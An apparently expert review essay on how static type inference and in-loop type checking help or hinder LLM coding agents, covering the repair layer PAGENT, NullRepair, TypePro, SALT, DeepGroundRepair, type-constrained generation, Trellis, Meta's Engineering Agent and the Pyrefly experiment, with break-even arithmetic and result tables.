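Suppose an agent solves a share *s* of its issues, and a repair layer then processes every patch. The layer repairs a share *r* of the failed patches and breaks a share *b* of the correct ones. Failed patches make up 1 − *s* of the total, so the repairs add (1 − *s*)*r* to the resolution rate. Correct patches make up *s*, so the damage subtracts *sb*:

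```
net gain   = (1 − s)r − sb
break-even:  b = r(1 − s)/s
```

Agentless solved 82 of 300 issues and failed on 218, of which PAGENT repaired 10, so *r* is 4.6%. The layer breaks even if it also spoils 10 of the 82 correct patches, or 12.2%. Here is how the limit changes if *r* stays the same and the agent improves:

| Issues solved | Correct patches per 300 | Failed patches per 300 | Repairs at r = 4.6% | Break-even b |
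|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27.3% (Agentless) | 82 | 218 | 10 | 12.2% |
| 50% | 150 | 150 | 6.9 | 4.6% |
| 80% | 240 | 60 | 2.8 | 1.1% |
| 96% | 288 | 12 | 0.6 | 0.2% |

If an agent solves 80% of issues, the repair layer stops being a net gain once it breaks about one in 90 correct patches. If the agent solves 96%, the limit is one in 500, and a layer that broke nothing would solve at most about half an additional issue in every 300.

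The 4.6% is a lower bound, because Xue and colleagues tried PAGENT only on the 114 issues that every agent had failed. If PAGENT also repaired 8.8% of Agentless's other 104 failures, as it did of those 114, all the break-even points would nearly double, to 23% for Agentless and 2.2% for an agent that solves 80% of issues. In a private codebase, though, the model can't have memorised the fixes, so *r* might be lower than on SWE-bench.

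Nobody has published *b* for PAGENT. Xue and colleagues could have estimated it by running the layer on the 256 correct patches from the same three agents. But even if the layer had broken none of them, *b* could still be as high as about 1.2%, by the rule of thumb that zero failures in *n* trials leaves a true failure rate of up to 3/*n*. That limit is low enough to show a benefit for Agentless, but slightly too high to show one for an agent whose patches are correct 80% of the time. For an agent at 96%, the test would need about 1,600 correct patches with no breakages. Weak tests would make *b* look smaller than it is, since they miss damage outside the code they cover.

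### Stronger agents

The bottom rows of the table describe current agents better than the top row does. OpenAI noted in February 2026 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and by July Claude Opus 5 had reached 96.0%. On SWE-bench Pro, which is meant to be harder, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months (OpenAI). After OpenAI found that many of Pro's tasks were broken, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks, and frontier systems now solve almost every task in the new version.

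These scores have the same weakness as PAGENT's repairs, because the fixes are public. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* stops agents from looking up solutions during the test, but a model may already have learned them in training. *SWE Atlas* notes that Anthropic tried to correct for this when it reported results for Claude Opus 4.7, by screening the SWE-bench sets for signs of memorisation and excluding the suspect tasks. In unfamiliar code, *s* is probably lower than the reported scores, which would leave more errors for a repair layer to fix.

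But *r* is unlikely to stay at 4.6% as agents improve. Some of the failures that remain on a benchmark come from its tests rather than from the patch. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue. OpenAI points out that many valid solutions fail for this reason. A type repair wouldn't make those solutions pass.

A repair layer can tolerate a higher rate of harmful rewrites if it leaves most patches alone. With an agent at 80%, a layer that rewrites everything breaks even when 1.1% of its rewrites of correct patches are harmful. If it rewrites only a tenth of the correct patches, that limit rises to 11%. Running the project's existing tests before and after each rewrite would also catch some of the harmful ones. PAGENT neither leaves most patches alone nor runs these tests, and it runs only after the agent has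 finished, when the agent can no longer reject a bad change.

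## 2025 to 2026: better inference for null values, nested data and tensors

Where PAGENT's static analysis could not determine a type, a language model guessed it. Several later systems extend the analysis so that the model has less to guess. NullRepair handles values that may be missing, TypePro and SALT infer undeclared types, and DeepGroundRepair corrects array dimensions in machine-learning programs. Another analysis, for tables in R, finds accesses to columns that don't exist but doesn't repair them. DeepGroundRepair was tested on complete programs written by language models, and the others were tested on existing human-written code. None was tested on patches that coding agents had written for existing projects.

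### NullRepair and missing checks

Java's `null` is the equivalent of Python's `None`, and calling a method on it stops the program. NullAway, a checker developed at Uber, treats whether a value can be null as part of its type. Programmers mark a field, parameter or return value as `@Nullable` if it can be null, and NullAway assumes that unmarked ones are never null. It reports an error if the program calls a method on a nullable value without checking it first, or stores one where null isn't allowed.

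Old projects don't have these marks. A companion tool adds them automatically, but some errors remain that only a change to the code can resolve. NullRepair, which *LLM-Based Repair of Static Nullability Errors* introduced in July 2025, works on these remaining errors. Here is the paper's main example in simplified form:

```java
class User {
    @Nullable MapView mapView;
    @Nullable MapView getMapView() { return mapView; }
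}

void updateLocation(User user) {
    move(user.getMapView().getCenter());   // error: getMapView() may return null
}
```

The checker can't determine what the program should do for a user without a map view, just as it couldn't determine what `last_heading` should return for a file without headings. When the researchers gave a model this error without further context, its fix skipped the move. NullRepair instead looks for code in the same project that already handles the case. For every symbol, it keeps an index of the methods and fields that use it. It labels each use unsafe if NullAway reports an error there and safe otherwise. In this example, it finds a safe use in another class:

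```java
if (user.getMapView() == null) {
    return new Point2D.Double(-1, -1);
}
return user.getMapView().getCenter();
```

The project evidently uses the point (−1, −1) when there is no map view. NullRepair includes this code in its prompt, and the model follows the convention:

```java
Point2D point = user.getMapView() == null
    ? new Point2D.Double(-1, -1)
    : user.getMapView().getCenter();
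move(point);
```

NullRepair tries simpler remedies before it asks for an edit like this. Its developers worked through 200 errors by hand and turned their decisions into a flowchart, which the program follows for each error:

1. If a fixed rewrite applies, use it. For example, `x.equals(y)` crashes when `x` is null, so NullRepair replaces it with `Objects.equals(x, y)`.
2. Otherwise, ask the model whether the report is a false alarm. The model can answer that it is unsure and request more code. If it decides that the alarm is false, NullRepair inserts a cast that tells the checker the value is not null.
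3. If the error is real and the program is storing a nullable value in a non-null place, mark that place as nullable. Then rerun the checker and send any new errors through the flowchart.
4. In the remaining cases, have the model rewrite the method, with the safe uses as examples.

The researchers compared NullRepair with two simpler methods on 1,119 remaining errors in 12 Java projects. One method sent the model a single prompt with the error and the surrounding code. The other used mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent that could explore the project, edit any file and run the build and NullAway. All three used OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

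| | NullRepair | Single prompt | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors resolved, of 1,119 | 704 (63%) | 802 (72%) | 878 (78%) |
| Unit tests failing afterwards, of 15,003 | 35 | 2,822 | 1,233 |
| Projects with a failing test, of 12 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Edits rated likely acceptable, of 75 | 29 (39%) | 16 (21%) | 18 (24%) |
| Cost per error | $0.05 | $0.003 | $0.04 |

NullRepair ranked last by the checker's count, but it did far less damage. In one project, a method returned null when it found no matching channel. Both of the other methods made it throw an exception instead, which removed the NullAway error. But a caller used the null as a signal to create a new channel, so the program could no longer create one. NullRepair used up its 50 queries on this error and left the code unchanged, which was the best outcome of the three even though it counts as a failure in the first row.

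The number of failing tests exaggerates the difference, because a single bad edit can break hundreds of tests. The jadx project accounts for 628 of mini-SWE-agent's 1,233 failures. Mockito accounts for 34 of NullRepair's 35, and mini-SWE-agent broke nothing there. The number of affected projects is less sensitive to single edits, but it still misses some damage because libgdx, the project with 40% of the errors, has only 98 tests. The comparison might also look different if the agent's instructions had told it to run the unit tests, which would have exposed many of its mistakes.

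Three of the paper's authors rated the edits without knowing which method had produced them. They considered 40% of NullRepair's edits likely unacceptable. They judged 42 of the 75 reports in this sample to be false alarms. NullRepair correctly classified 33 of those 42, but it also classified 6 of the 33 real errors as false alarms. When the error is real, the inserted cast hides a possible crash.

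### TypePro: following a value into other functions

A similar tool for Python would often have to infer the types first. This is hardest for a parameter whose type isn't apparent from the function's own code. Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *TypePro*, give an example from a machine-learning project, shown here in shortened form:

```python
def MakeBatchBuilder(model):
    steps = model.message_passing_step_count
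    return DataflowGgnnBatchBuilder(vocabulary=model.vocabulary)

def TrainDataflowGGNN(vocab):
    obj = Ggnn(vocabulary=vocab)
    batches = MakeBatchBuilder(model=obj)
```

To find the type of `model`, TypePro collects a slice, the set of statements that affect it. TypePro goes from the parameter to the call that supplies `obj`, then to the line that creates `obj`, and finally to the definition of the class `Ggnn`. An earlier tool, TypeGen, stopped at the call, so its language model wasn't given the code that creates `obj`. One of its guesses was `model.vocabulary`, which isn't a type.

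TypePro also keeps a list of classes with their methods and fields, taken from the project and from 5,000 popular packages for each language. It compares this list with the attributes that the code reads and suggests matching classes to the model. In this example, the code reads `message_passing_step_count` and `vocabulary`, so the list points to `Ggnn`, as the slice does.

TypePro's first answer exactly matched the reference type in 88.9% of cases on a Python dataset and 86.6% on a TypeScript dataset, 7.1 and 10.3 percentage points above the next best tool. The paper's introduction gives a different figure for Python, 87.8%. The published description of PAGENT doesn't explain how the tool follows values from one function to another, and this kind of slicing would fill that gap.

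### SALT: asking the model only when necessary

Sending a model the relevant code for every variable is expensive, and often the analysis can work out the type alone. Oh, Pradel and Oh (2026), in *Prompt Less, Infer More*, built a system called SALT that adds the types it can determine statically and asks a model for the rest. A simplified version of their example shows how the two parts alternate:

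```python
class String:
    def kind(self, name: str) -> str: ...

def get_paths() -> list[str]: ...

def internal(name):
    return pack(get_paths(), name)

def external(name):
    return pack(external_func(), name)

def pack(paths, name):
    k = String()
    return [(norm(p), k.kind(name)) for p in paths]

def norm(path):
    return path.rstrip()
```

SALT gathers evidence in two directions. Forward analysis records what callers pass to a parameter. For the parameter `paths`, the caller `internal` passes a list of strings and the caller `external` passes something unknown. Backward analysis records what the function does with a parameter. `pack` passes `name` to `String.kind`, which takes text, so `name` should be text in `pack` and also in the two functions that call it.

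Backward evidence can be too broad. Python's `open` accepts a path as text, bytes or a path object, but a function that calls `open` may only receive text. SALT therefore relies on a called function's declared types only if they allow a single type and the callers provide no type information. An `isinstance` check in the function's own code is stronger evidence, and SALT always includes the type named in the check.

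The type of `paths` is still unsettled, so SALT queries the model, starting with `pack` because it is connected to more unfinished functions than any other. The prompt includes a short note that one caller passes `list[str]` and the other an unknown type. If the model identifies `paths` as a list of strings and the return value of `pack` as a list of pairs of strings, the static analysis can finish the other three functions without another query.

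Oh and colleagues tested SALT on 12 popular Python projects from which they had removed all annotations. They compared it with Aider, one of the agents whose patches PAGENT had repaired. In this experiment, Aider only added annotations. An annotation counted as correct if it matched the developers' own.

| Model | Aider, correct | SALT, correct | Aider, cost | SALT, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 72.0% | 76.8% | run locally | run locally |
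| gpt-oss | 82.4% | 84.1% | $35.25 | $9.59 |
| GLM-4.7 | 84.1% | 85.8% | $285.08 | $61.19 |
| GPT-5.5, on a tenth of the files | 92.7% | 93.1% | $73.42 | $18.49 |

The gain in accuracy is largest for the weakest model and almost disappears with GPT-5.5, at about six of 1,606 annotations. SALT still cuts the cost by roughly three quarters, partly because its notes on types are short. Oh and colleagues calculated that a note averages 26 tokens per parameter, compared with about 1,830 for the code a model would otherwise have to read.

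Without any model, SALT's static analysis correctly filled in 27.2% of the places where an annotation belonged, and 95.4% of the annotations it added were correct. These types are reliable, but a repair tool limited to them would have no type information for most variables.

The analysis can also correct a model's assumptions. In the packaging tool poetry, one function takes a certificate path as a `Path` object or `None`. Aider, running GLM-4.7, had access to the calling code but still inferred that the path was probably a string. If an agent made the same assumption in a patch and called `cert.endswith(".pem")`, the program would crash with an `AttributeError`, because `Path` objects have no `endswith` method.

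Across Gemma 4, gpt-oss and GLM-4.7, Aider also produced 82.3% more annotations consisting only of `Any` than SALT did. About two thirds of Aider's `Any`-only annotations did not match the developers' annotations, compared with about half of SALT's. But the type checker Pyrefly reported similar numbers of errors for the two systems, which shows that error counts are a poor measure of annotation quality.

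Static evidence can also mislead the model. In about 2% of the places where SALT had static type information, it got the type wrong and Aider got it right. Most of the static analysis's own mistakes (121 of 169) were overly narrow types. In rich, a library for formatting terminal output, the project's own code passes only text as a table's `border_style`, so SALT inferred `str`. The developers had declared a wider type because users may also pass a `Style` object. A repair tool that relied on the narrow type might add a conversion to text and break those users' programs, and the project's tests wouldn't detect this if they pass only text.

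### Shape inference and DeepGroundRepair

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions, and its shape is the list of their sizes. Ordinary types don't record shapes, so a separate analysis, shape inference, applies each operation's rule to the shapes of its inputs. For a matrix product, the rule is:

```
(m × n) · (n × p) = (m × p)
```

The two inner numbers must be equal. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepGroundRepair*, show a program by the model Gemma-12B that breaks this rule. The relevant lines are:

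```python
self.fc1 = nn.Linear(in_features=512*7*7, out_features=1024)
# later, when the program runs:
x = self.flatten(x)    # shape (1, 401408)
x = self.fc1(x)        # (1 × 401408) · (25088 × 1024): fails
```

The layer `fc1` takes 512 × 7 × 7 = 25,088 numbers but receives 401,408, 16 times as many. The wrong number is in the first line, although Python reports the failure at the last line.

DeepGroundRepair finds it by combining static analysis with a trial run. It parses the program to find the tensor operations, then runs it and records every tensor's shape until the crash. It then traces the tensors from the failing line back to the layer responsible and hides the suspicious setting, here `in_features`. The language model receives the program with the recorded shapes as comments and fills in the hidden value.

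The repair is harder when two branches of a network have to produce the same shape. In another program, one branch produced a 14 × 14 image and the other a 28 × 28 image, each with 16 channels, and the program tried to add them. The second branch ended in a convolution, which slides a small window over the image. The height of its output depends on the input height, the padding added at the edges, the height of the window and the stride (the distance the window moves at each step):

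```
output = ⌊(input + 2·padding − window) / stride + 1⌋

stride 1:  ⌊(28 + 2·1 − 3) / 1 + 1⌋ = 28
stride 2:  ⌊(28 + 2·1 − 3) / 2 + 1⌋ = 14
```

In such cases, DeepGroundRepair gives the model this formula, asks for several combinations of settings, and uses a small solver to check which produce the required shape. In this program, changing the stride from 1 to 2 fixed the mismatch.

DeepGroundRepair also looks up the documentation of library functions before any repair, to help the model write the program. Ma and colleagues tested the system on 100 tasks with six open models of 3 to 27 billion parameters and three machine-learning libraries. On average, 58.2% of its final programs ran without an error in TensorFlow, compared with 51.2% for the best alternative for that library. The corresponding figures were 41.2% and 31.3% in PyTorch, and 31.5% and 19.5% in PaddlePaddle.

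They then removed one part of the system at a time, using two of the models:

| Programs that ran | TensorFlow | PyTorch | PaddlePaddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 59.0% | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Without looking up documentation | 53.5% | 46.0% | 18.0% |
| Without tracing the fault to a layer | 59.5% | 35.0% | 28.0% |
| Without explicit shapes | 46.5% | 26.5% | 21.5% |

Removing the shapes reduced the number of working programs by about a third on average, more than either of the other changes. PAGENT's evaluation had no comparable test, so this is better evidence that facts computed from a program help a model repair it. Tracing made less difference, although the researchers found that the reported line was not the source of the fault in 94.2% of 120 failures. That percentage overstates the problem, because it includes cases like `fc1`, where the failing line names the faulty layer but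 the layer is defined elsewhere.

A repair can make a program run and still be wrong. Setting `in_features` to 401,408 would resolve the mismatch, but the layer would then have 411 million weights instead of 26 million. The real mistake may have been a missing step that should have shrunk the image to 7 × 7. To check whether repairs preserved a program's meaning, Ma and colleagues compared the number of lines before and after, and this edit would pass that test.

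### Columns and rows in R

Tables present a similar problem, because a program can add or remove columns as it runs. Gerstl, Sihler and Tichy (2026), in *Inferring the Shape of Data Frames in R Programs using Abstract Interpretation*, track the columns and rows of data frames, R's standard tables, without running the program. In abstract interpretation, an analysis carries out each operation on a description of the possible values instead of on actual values. This program is adapted from theirs:

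```r
people <- data.frame(id = 1:4, age = c(25, 50, 32, 28),
                     score = c(65, 85, 40, 90))
people <- people %>%
  filter(age > 30) %>%
  mutate(level = score / max(score)) %>%
  select(id, age, level)
mean(people$score)                     # this column no longer exists
```

| After this operation | Columns | Rows |
|---|---|---|
| `data.frame` | id, age, score | 4 |
| `filter` | id, age, score | 0 to 4 |
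| `mutate` | id, age, score, level | 0 to 4 |
| `select` | id, age, level | 0 to 4 |

The analysis doesn't evaluate the condition in `filter`, so it allows for any number of rows up to four. After `select`, `score` is no longer among the possible columns, so the analysis flags the last line. R itself would continue, returning an empty value for the missing column, and `mean` would then give "not available" with a warning.

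When a program branches, the analysis keeps two sets of columns, those that must exist and those that may exist. Where the branches meet again, it takes the intersection of the must-exist sets and the union of the may-exist sets. The same idea would suit Python dictionary keys. In the Django issue that PAGENT repaired, drop-down options have no `id` and checkboxes normally do, so `id` would belong only to the keys that may exist. An analysis could then have flagged `attrs['id']` as unsafe without a model's guess. But it would also need to follow values through the project's own functions, which the R version doesn't yet do.

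On 78 scripts that the researchers could run for comparison, the analysis never excluded a shape that occurred. But across 33,314 scripts from research publications, it found some information about the shape for only 42.1% of the operations on data frames and the exact shape for only 0.9%, partly because many scripts read their tables from files that weren't available. For scripts with all their files, the figures rose to 58.7% and 4.2%.

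A repair tool could use these results to show a model which operation removed a column and which columns remain. For `people$score`, the model could then keep the column in `select`, calculate the mean earlier or use `level` instead. In 4 of the 40 scripts where Gerstl and colleagues found what they believe are real errors, the only mistake was a wrongly capitalised column name, and the repair would be nearly automatic. In another 11, the data file lacked the column, so editing the code may not help.

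The repair tool shouldn't treat every report as a real error, because the analysis also raised false alarms in 235 scripts, mostly over R features it doesn't support. The analysis takes less than a second per script on average, so the tool could run it before and after a patch and use only the new reports. That would remove the false alarms about old code, but not those about lines the agent added.

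### Familiar and unfamiliar code

All of these systems except the R analysis use a language model where static analysis falls short. How well the model infers types may depend on whether it has seen the code before. Dong, Xu and colleagues tested this in *Unmasking the Type Inference Capabilities of LLMs for Java Code Snippets*, using short Java programs without import statements. In such a program, `Logger` might refer to the class in Java's own library or to one from another package, and the methods the program calls usually show which.

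The usual benchmark for this task, StatType-SO, has been public since 2017. The researchers found all 267 of its programs, along with their answers, in the training data of the model StarCoder2. They then generated 300 new programs, called ThaliaType, from the same six libraries. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of a tool's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers it finds.

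| Tool | StatType-SO | ThaliaType |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 | 81.7% | 27.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 84.9% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.3% | 49.1% |
| SnR, which uses no language model | 93.4% | 84.3% |

SnR uses a database of library methods to work out which types satisfy all the constraints in the code. It scored slightly below GPT-4o on the old benchmark and far above it on the new one.

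Memorisation explains only part of the drop, because the programs in ThaliaType also use much rarer types. Types that appear in fewer than 100 files on GitHub make up 37% of the answers in ThaliaType and 2% in StatType-SO. In ThaliaType, GPT-4o found 10% of these rare types and 95% of the types that appear in at least 100,000 files. Overall, it found 45% of the types in ThaliaType, compared with 95% in StatType-SO. If ThaliaType had the same mix of common and rare types as StatType-SO, GPT-4o would have found about 80% of them. By this estimate, rare types account for about 35 points of the 50-point drop, and the other 15 come from memorisation or other differences between the two sets of programs.

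The models in the study date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better. But the weakness with rare types matters for repair because a project's own classes are rare by definition, and no model has seen the classes in a private codebase during training. SnR found 74% of the rarest types in the new programs because its method doesn't depend on how common a type is.

The scores of both SALT and Aider may also be inflated. SALT's 12 test projects are well known and their annotated versions are public, so the models may have remembered some of the annotations that Oh and colleagues removed. On private code, SALT's static analysis should work about as well as before, but its language model may do less well.

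### When the evidence comes from a faulty patch

These tools infer what a value should be from how the program uses it. If an agent's patch is faulty, its wrong uses of the value become part of the evidence, a problem that didn't arise in the tools' tests.

Suppose every existing caller of a function passes the order quantity as a number, and an agent adds a call that passes text. SALT combines the types from all the callers, so it would infer `int | str` for the parameter, and the new call would match that type. If the function adds 1 to the quantity, a checker would report an error on that line, although the fault is in the agent's call. If the function multiplies the quantity by 2, as in the `"33"` example, the checker would report nothing.

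NullRepair has a similar weakness. It treats a use as safe if the checker accepts it, so an agent's badly chosen default could become the example for the next repair.

A repair layer could avoid much of this by inferring types from the unpatched code and checking the new lines against them. In the example, the parameter would have the type `int`, and the checker would report the agent's call. This wouldn't work for functions that the patch introduces, or when the issue requires a function to accept a new type. In the scikit-learn issue about pandas columns, for instance, the old code rejected the values that the fix had to allow.

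## 2025 to 2026: running the checker while the agent works

A repair layer such as PAGENT runs after the agent has finished, too late for the agent to change its approach. From 2025 on, several research groups began running the checker while the agent was still editing, so that it could respond to an error by correcting the line, searching for related code or choosing a different solution.

Into (2026), in *Type Errors for Better Agent-Assisted Development*, gives the example of an agent that has to add an argument to a function. It updates 47 calls and reports that it has finished, but it has missed one. In Python, the result might look like this:

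```python
def send(order, currency):     # the agent added currency
    ...

send(order, "EUR")             # one of the calls it updated
send(order)                    # the call it missed
```

The missed call may be in a file that the patch doesn't change, so nothing in the diff looks wrong. A type checker that covers the whole project can report it, unless it skips the surrounding function for lack of annotations. An agent that gets this report can update the call, or it can give `currency` a default value, which would make the other 47 edits unnecessary.

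### Type-constrained generation

A language model writes code one token at a time, and a token is a short piece of text such as a symbol, a word or part of a word. The earliest moment to check types is therefore before each token enters the program. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, presented a method for this at PLDI, a conference on programming languages. Their example is an unfinished function in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with static types:

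```typescript
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

`parseInt` reads a whole number from text, but `num` is already a number. Here are five ways to continue:

| Continuation | Allowed by the syntax | Allowed by the types | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | no | no | The bracket is still open |
| `ber` | yes | no | No variable has the name `number` |
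| `()` | yes | no | `num` is not a function |
| `, 10)` | yes | no | `parseInt` needs text |
| `.toString()` | yes | yes | This converts the number to text |

Without constraints, the model CodeLlama 34B continued with `, 10)`, and the program didn't compile. With them, it chose `.toString()`.

An ordinary type checker can't make these decisions, because it expects a complete program. Mündler and colleagues wrote a checker that works out whether an unfinished program can still become a well-typed one:

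1. It keeps track of the declared variables, their types and the type that the current position requires. Here it has a number and needs text.
2. It searches for a chain of operations that leads from one type to the other. A number has a method `toString`, and calling that method produces text.
3. If the model proposes a token that fits no such chain, the checker sets the token's probability to zero and the model picks again.

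The checker rarely rejected a token. With the smallest model, it accepted the first proposed token 99.4% of the time. Even so, the median time per program rose by 39% on one benchmark and 52% on the other.

The tests covered six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters and two collections of short programming exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. When the models wrote HumanEval solutions from scratch, 292 of 3,816 programs failed to compile without constraints and 94 with them. The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less, by a relative average of 3.5% for new code and 5.0% for code translated from Python. For Qwen2.5 32B, the HumanEval pass rate went from 79.6% to 81.8%. The gain was largest, at 37%, when the models repaired programs that didn't compile.

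Mündler and colleagues also report that, on average, 94% of the compile errors came from failed type checks and only 6% from syntax. These are shares of compile errors, not of all failures. Qwen2.5 32B, for example, had 17 compile errors on HumanEval, none of them syntax errors, but about 130 of its 636 programs failed, so compile errors explain only about 13% of the failures. TypeScript's type checks also catch more than wrong conversions, including undeclared names, missing arguments and functions that can end without returning a value. The 94% figure therefore doesn't show that types cause most of the failures in agents' patches.

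### When the constraints do harm

Mündler and colleagues measured the gains in a way that favoured their method. Their checker supports only part of TypeScript, so they kept every unconstrained program that compiled and used a constrained second attempt only for the rest. The constraints therefore could not spoil a program that already compiled.

In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) applied the constraints to every program, using the same six models. Unconstrained generation passed more tests in all 24 combinations of model, benchmark and randomness setting, and the difference was statistically significant in 22. At the lowest randomness setting, Qwen2.5 32B passed 82.3% of the HumanEval tasks without constraints and 72.3% with them.

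They attribute the loss to valid code that the checker rejects. In TypeScript, a function may call a helper that appears further down in the file, but the checker doesn't support this. A model that would have called the helper before writing it has to continue another way, often with code it assigns a very low probability, and it may never get back to a sensible program. Many constrained programs ran into the time or length limit. Mündler and colleagues had seen this too. When their checker stopped CodeLlama from using a `sort` method that numbers don't have, the model wrote `toString` instead and then an endless chain of further text operations.

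A complete checker, meaning one that accepts every valid program, can avoid this problem. Biagiola and colleagues also tested constraints on syntax alone, where completeness is feasible. These constraints raised the number of correct programs by 2.5% for a model with 32 billion parameters and by up to 54% for one with 2 billion. Completeness is much harder for types. The TypeScript compiler has about 427,000 lines of code, compared with about 11,000 in the constrained-generation system.

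The method also needs the probability of every possible next token, which commercial providers don't usually offer. Providers could still run it on their own servers, where similar constraints already guarantee well-formed JSON.

### Telling the model what is wrong

Blocking a token gives the model no explanation, and it can't go back to change what it has already written. Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Compilation*, illustrate the problem in Rust, a language whose compiler also checks how a program shares its data:

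```rust
let tag = &msg[..HEADER_SIZE];         // refers to text inside msg
msg.drain(..HEADER_SIZE);              // removes that text from msg
let prio = tag.starts_with("HIGH");    // tag still refers to it
```

Rust doesn't allow a program to change `msg` while `tag` still refers to part of it. The conflict becomes unavoidable on the third line, when the model writes `tag.`, so a token filter would intervene there. But the sensible repair is to copy the text with `to_string()` on the first line, and a filter can't make the model go back and revise that line.

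Their alternative sends the unfinished program to the real Rust compiler. A small program first closes the open brackets and fills the gaps with placeholders that fit any type. If the compiler still finds an error, the model receives the error message and can revise any of the code so far. This works with commercial models and doesn't require rewriting the compiler. In tests with seven models, it led to fewer compile errors and more correct programs than feedback on finished files in most combinations of model and task.

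In *Trellis*, Du, Ou and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to a full coding agent, OpenCode. They first measured how three open models with 30 to 120 billion parameters handled compile errors in C, C++ and TypeScript projects. Depending on the model, 24–37% of the attempts that produced a patch introduced at least one compile error at some point. Of the attempts that introduced an error, 30–74% still had a compile error in the final patch.

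In most of the attempts that ended with compile errors, the agent had compiled the affected file after introducing each error and submitted the broken patch anyway. Only 17–38% of these attempts contained an error that the agent had never checked for. Running the checker automatically would therefore not be enough for every agent, because it also matters what the agent does with the result.

Trellis compiles each edit while the model is writing it. When the compiler reports an error, Trellis returns to an earlier point in the edit, such as the end of a statement, inserts a comment warning about the error, and lets the model continue from there. It uses past attempts to estimate how much effort another try would take. If a local fix no longer seems worthwhile, it passes the error messages to the agent, which can then edit other files or change its plan. Trellis also allows some errors that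 a later edit may resolve. For example, changing a function's arguments breaks its callers until the agent updates them.

Local fixes are often enough. More than half of the repairs that Du and colleagues observed changed one to five lines, and 40–60% needed no change outside the original edit. Trellis increased the share of patches that compiled by up to 13% and the share that passed the tests by up to 11%, while using about as many tokens as OpenCode alone.

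### Meta's Engineering Agent

*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, July 2025) describes an agent that repairs failing tests at Meta. The agent runs on Meta's Llama models and alternates between reasoning and taking one of 15 actions, such as searching the code, editing a file or running the tests. If an edit causes static-analysis errors, the agent receives them with a request to review the change.

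The best-known result is that the agent solved 28.5% of the tasks alone and 42.3% with static analysis and test feedback. This comparison changes two things at once, so it doesn't show how much the static analysis contributed. The researchers also tested each kind of feedback separately, on the same 123 test failures:

| Feedback during the work | Tasks solved | Solve rate | Typical number of steps |
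|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 28.5% | 6.8 |
| Static analysis | 42 | 34.1% | 8.4 |
| Tests | 54 | 43.9% | 12.2 |
| Static analysis and tests | 52 | 42.3% | 11.8 |

Static analysis on its own added seven solved tasks. When the agent already had test feedback, adding static analysis reduced the number of solved tasks by two, a difference small enough to be chance. Most or all of the gain in the headline comparison therefore seems to come from the tests.

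However, the tests had an unusual advantage because the agent could run the same tests that decided whether it had solved the task. The comparison between 28.5% and 34.1% is more relevant when the agent has no such tests, as on SWE-bench.

Even those two figures don't measure the effect of type checking. The tasks came from projects in 15 programming languages, and the static tools included linters, which look for suspicious patterns and style violations as well as errors. The paper doesn't show which kind of report helped with each of the seven additional tasks.

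Maddila and colleagues chose to use both kinds of feedback together in everyday use, partly because this reduced the rate of errors during runs from 1.0% to 0.2%. Between February and April 2025, the agent submitted 1,589 fixes, and engineers merged 405 of them (25.5%). Some engineers complained that it had submitted changes that failed linters and other automatic checks. The team concluded that more of these checks should run inside the loop, where the agent could still respond to them.

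### The Pyrefly experiment

Meta also develops the Python type checker Pyrefly and its older counterpart, Pyre. Pyrefly's *Talk* (2026), the transcript of a presentation at a Python conference in May, describes an experiment in which the team gave agents the same tasks with and without a type checker. The team ran the experiment on Meta's own code, where most types are declared, and again on SWE-bench Verified, where few are.

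| | Meta's internal benchmark | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Type coverage | higher | generally low |
| Type checker | Pyre | Pyrefly |
| Models | Claude Opus | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.3 |
| Effect on success rate | from about 80% to 84% | no meaningful change |

bernat.tech's *PyCon US 2026 Typing Summit Recap* (2026) gives the exact success rates on the well-typed code as 79.6% and 83.9%. The agent also took 21% fewer steps and finished 14% faster. The increase of 4.3 percentage points means that about a fifth of the failures disappeared. Unlike the repair rate that Xue and colleagues measured for PAGENT, this is a net result. The experiment included tasks that the agent could solve without help, so any that the checker's reports spoiled would have lowered the second figure.

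On SWE-bench Verified, the checker's reports often distracted the agents. In projects with few annotations, the checker finds many problems unrelated to the issue, such as imports it can't resolve or attributes it doesn't recognize. The agents tried to fix these in neighbouring code instead of working on the bug.

The team concludes that type checking helps only in well-typed code. This is consistent with how `Any` hides errors, but the two runs also used different tasks, models and checkers, any of which could have contributed to the different results. The Pyrefly team lists several of these differences as open questions and suggests repeating the experiment on well-typed open-source projects. The transcript doesn't give the number of internal tasks or repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the 4.3 points might be due to chance.

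The researchers also have an interest in the outcome because they build the checker. But they published a result unfavorable to their product, since the gain came with Pyre, and Pyrefly was part of the run that showed no benefit.

### When and how to report errors

The Pyrefly team reported that how the errors reached the agent mattered at least as much as the errors themselves. The models seldom used the checker when merely told it was available, so the team built a simple agent that ran it automatically. Running it after each edit worked best. When the checker ran only once, at the end of the task, the models never went back to fix anything.

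Models also responded better to errors that arrived as a separate step in the conversation than to errors in the same message that confirmed an edit. Meta's Engineering Agent reported errors in a message that began by confirming that the edit had succeeded, so it may have benefited less from static analysis than it could have.

Even a report of zero errors was useful, because without regular confirmation the models sometimes kept rechecking their earlier work. bernat.tech adds, without giving figures, that with the checker in the loop the agent stopped reintroducing old bugs while fixing new ones.

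Claude tried to fix every error it saw, which helped when the reports were relevant but otherwise diverted it from its task. GPT kept to its task and ignored the errors unless the surrounding program forced it to deal with them. Both models were already a little old when the team presented the results, because usage limits on newer models kept the team from running many tests in parallel. Newer models may need less supervision, or a different kind.

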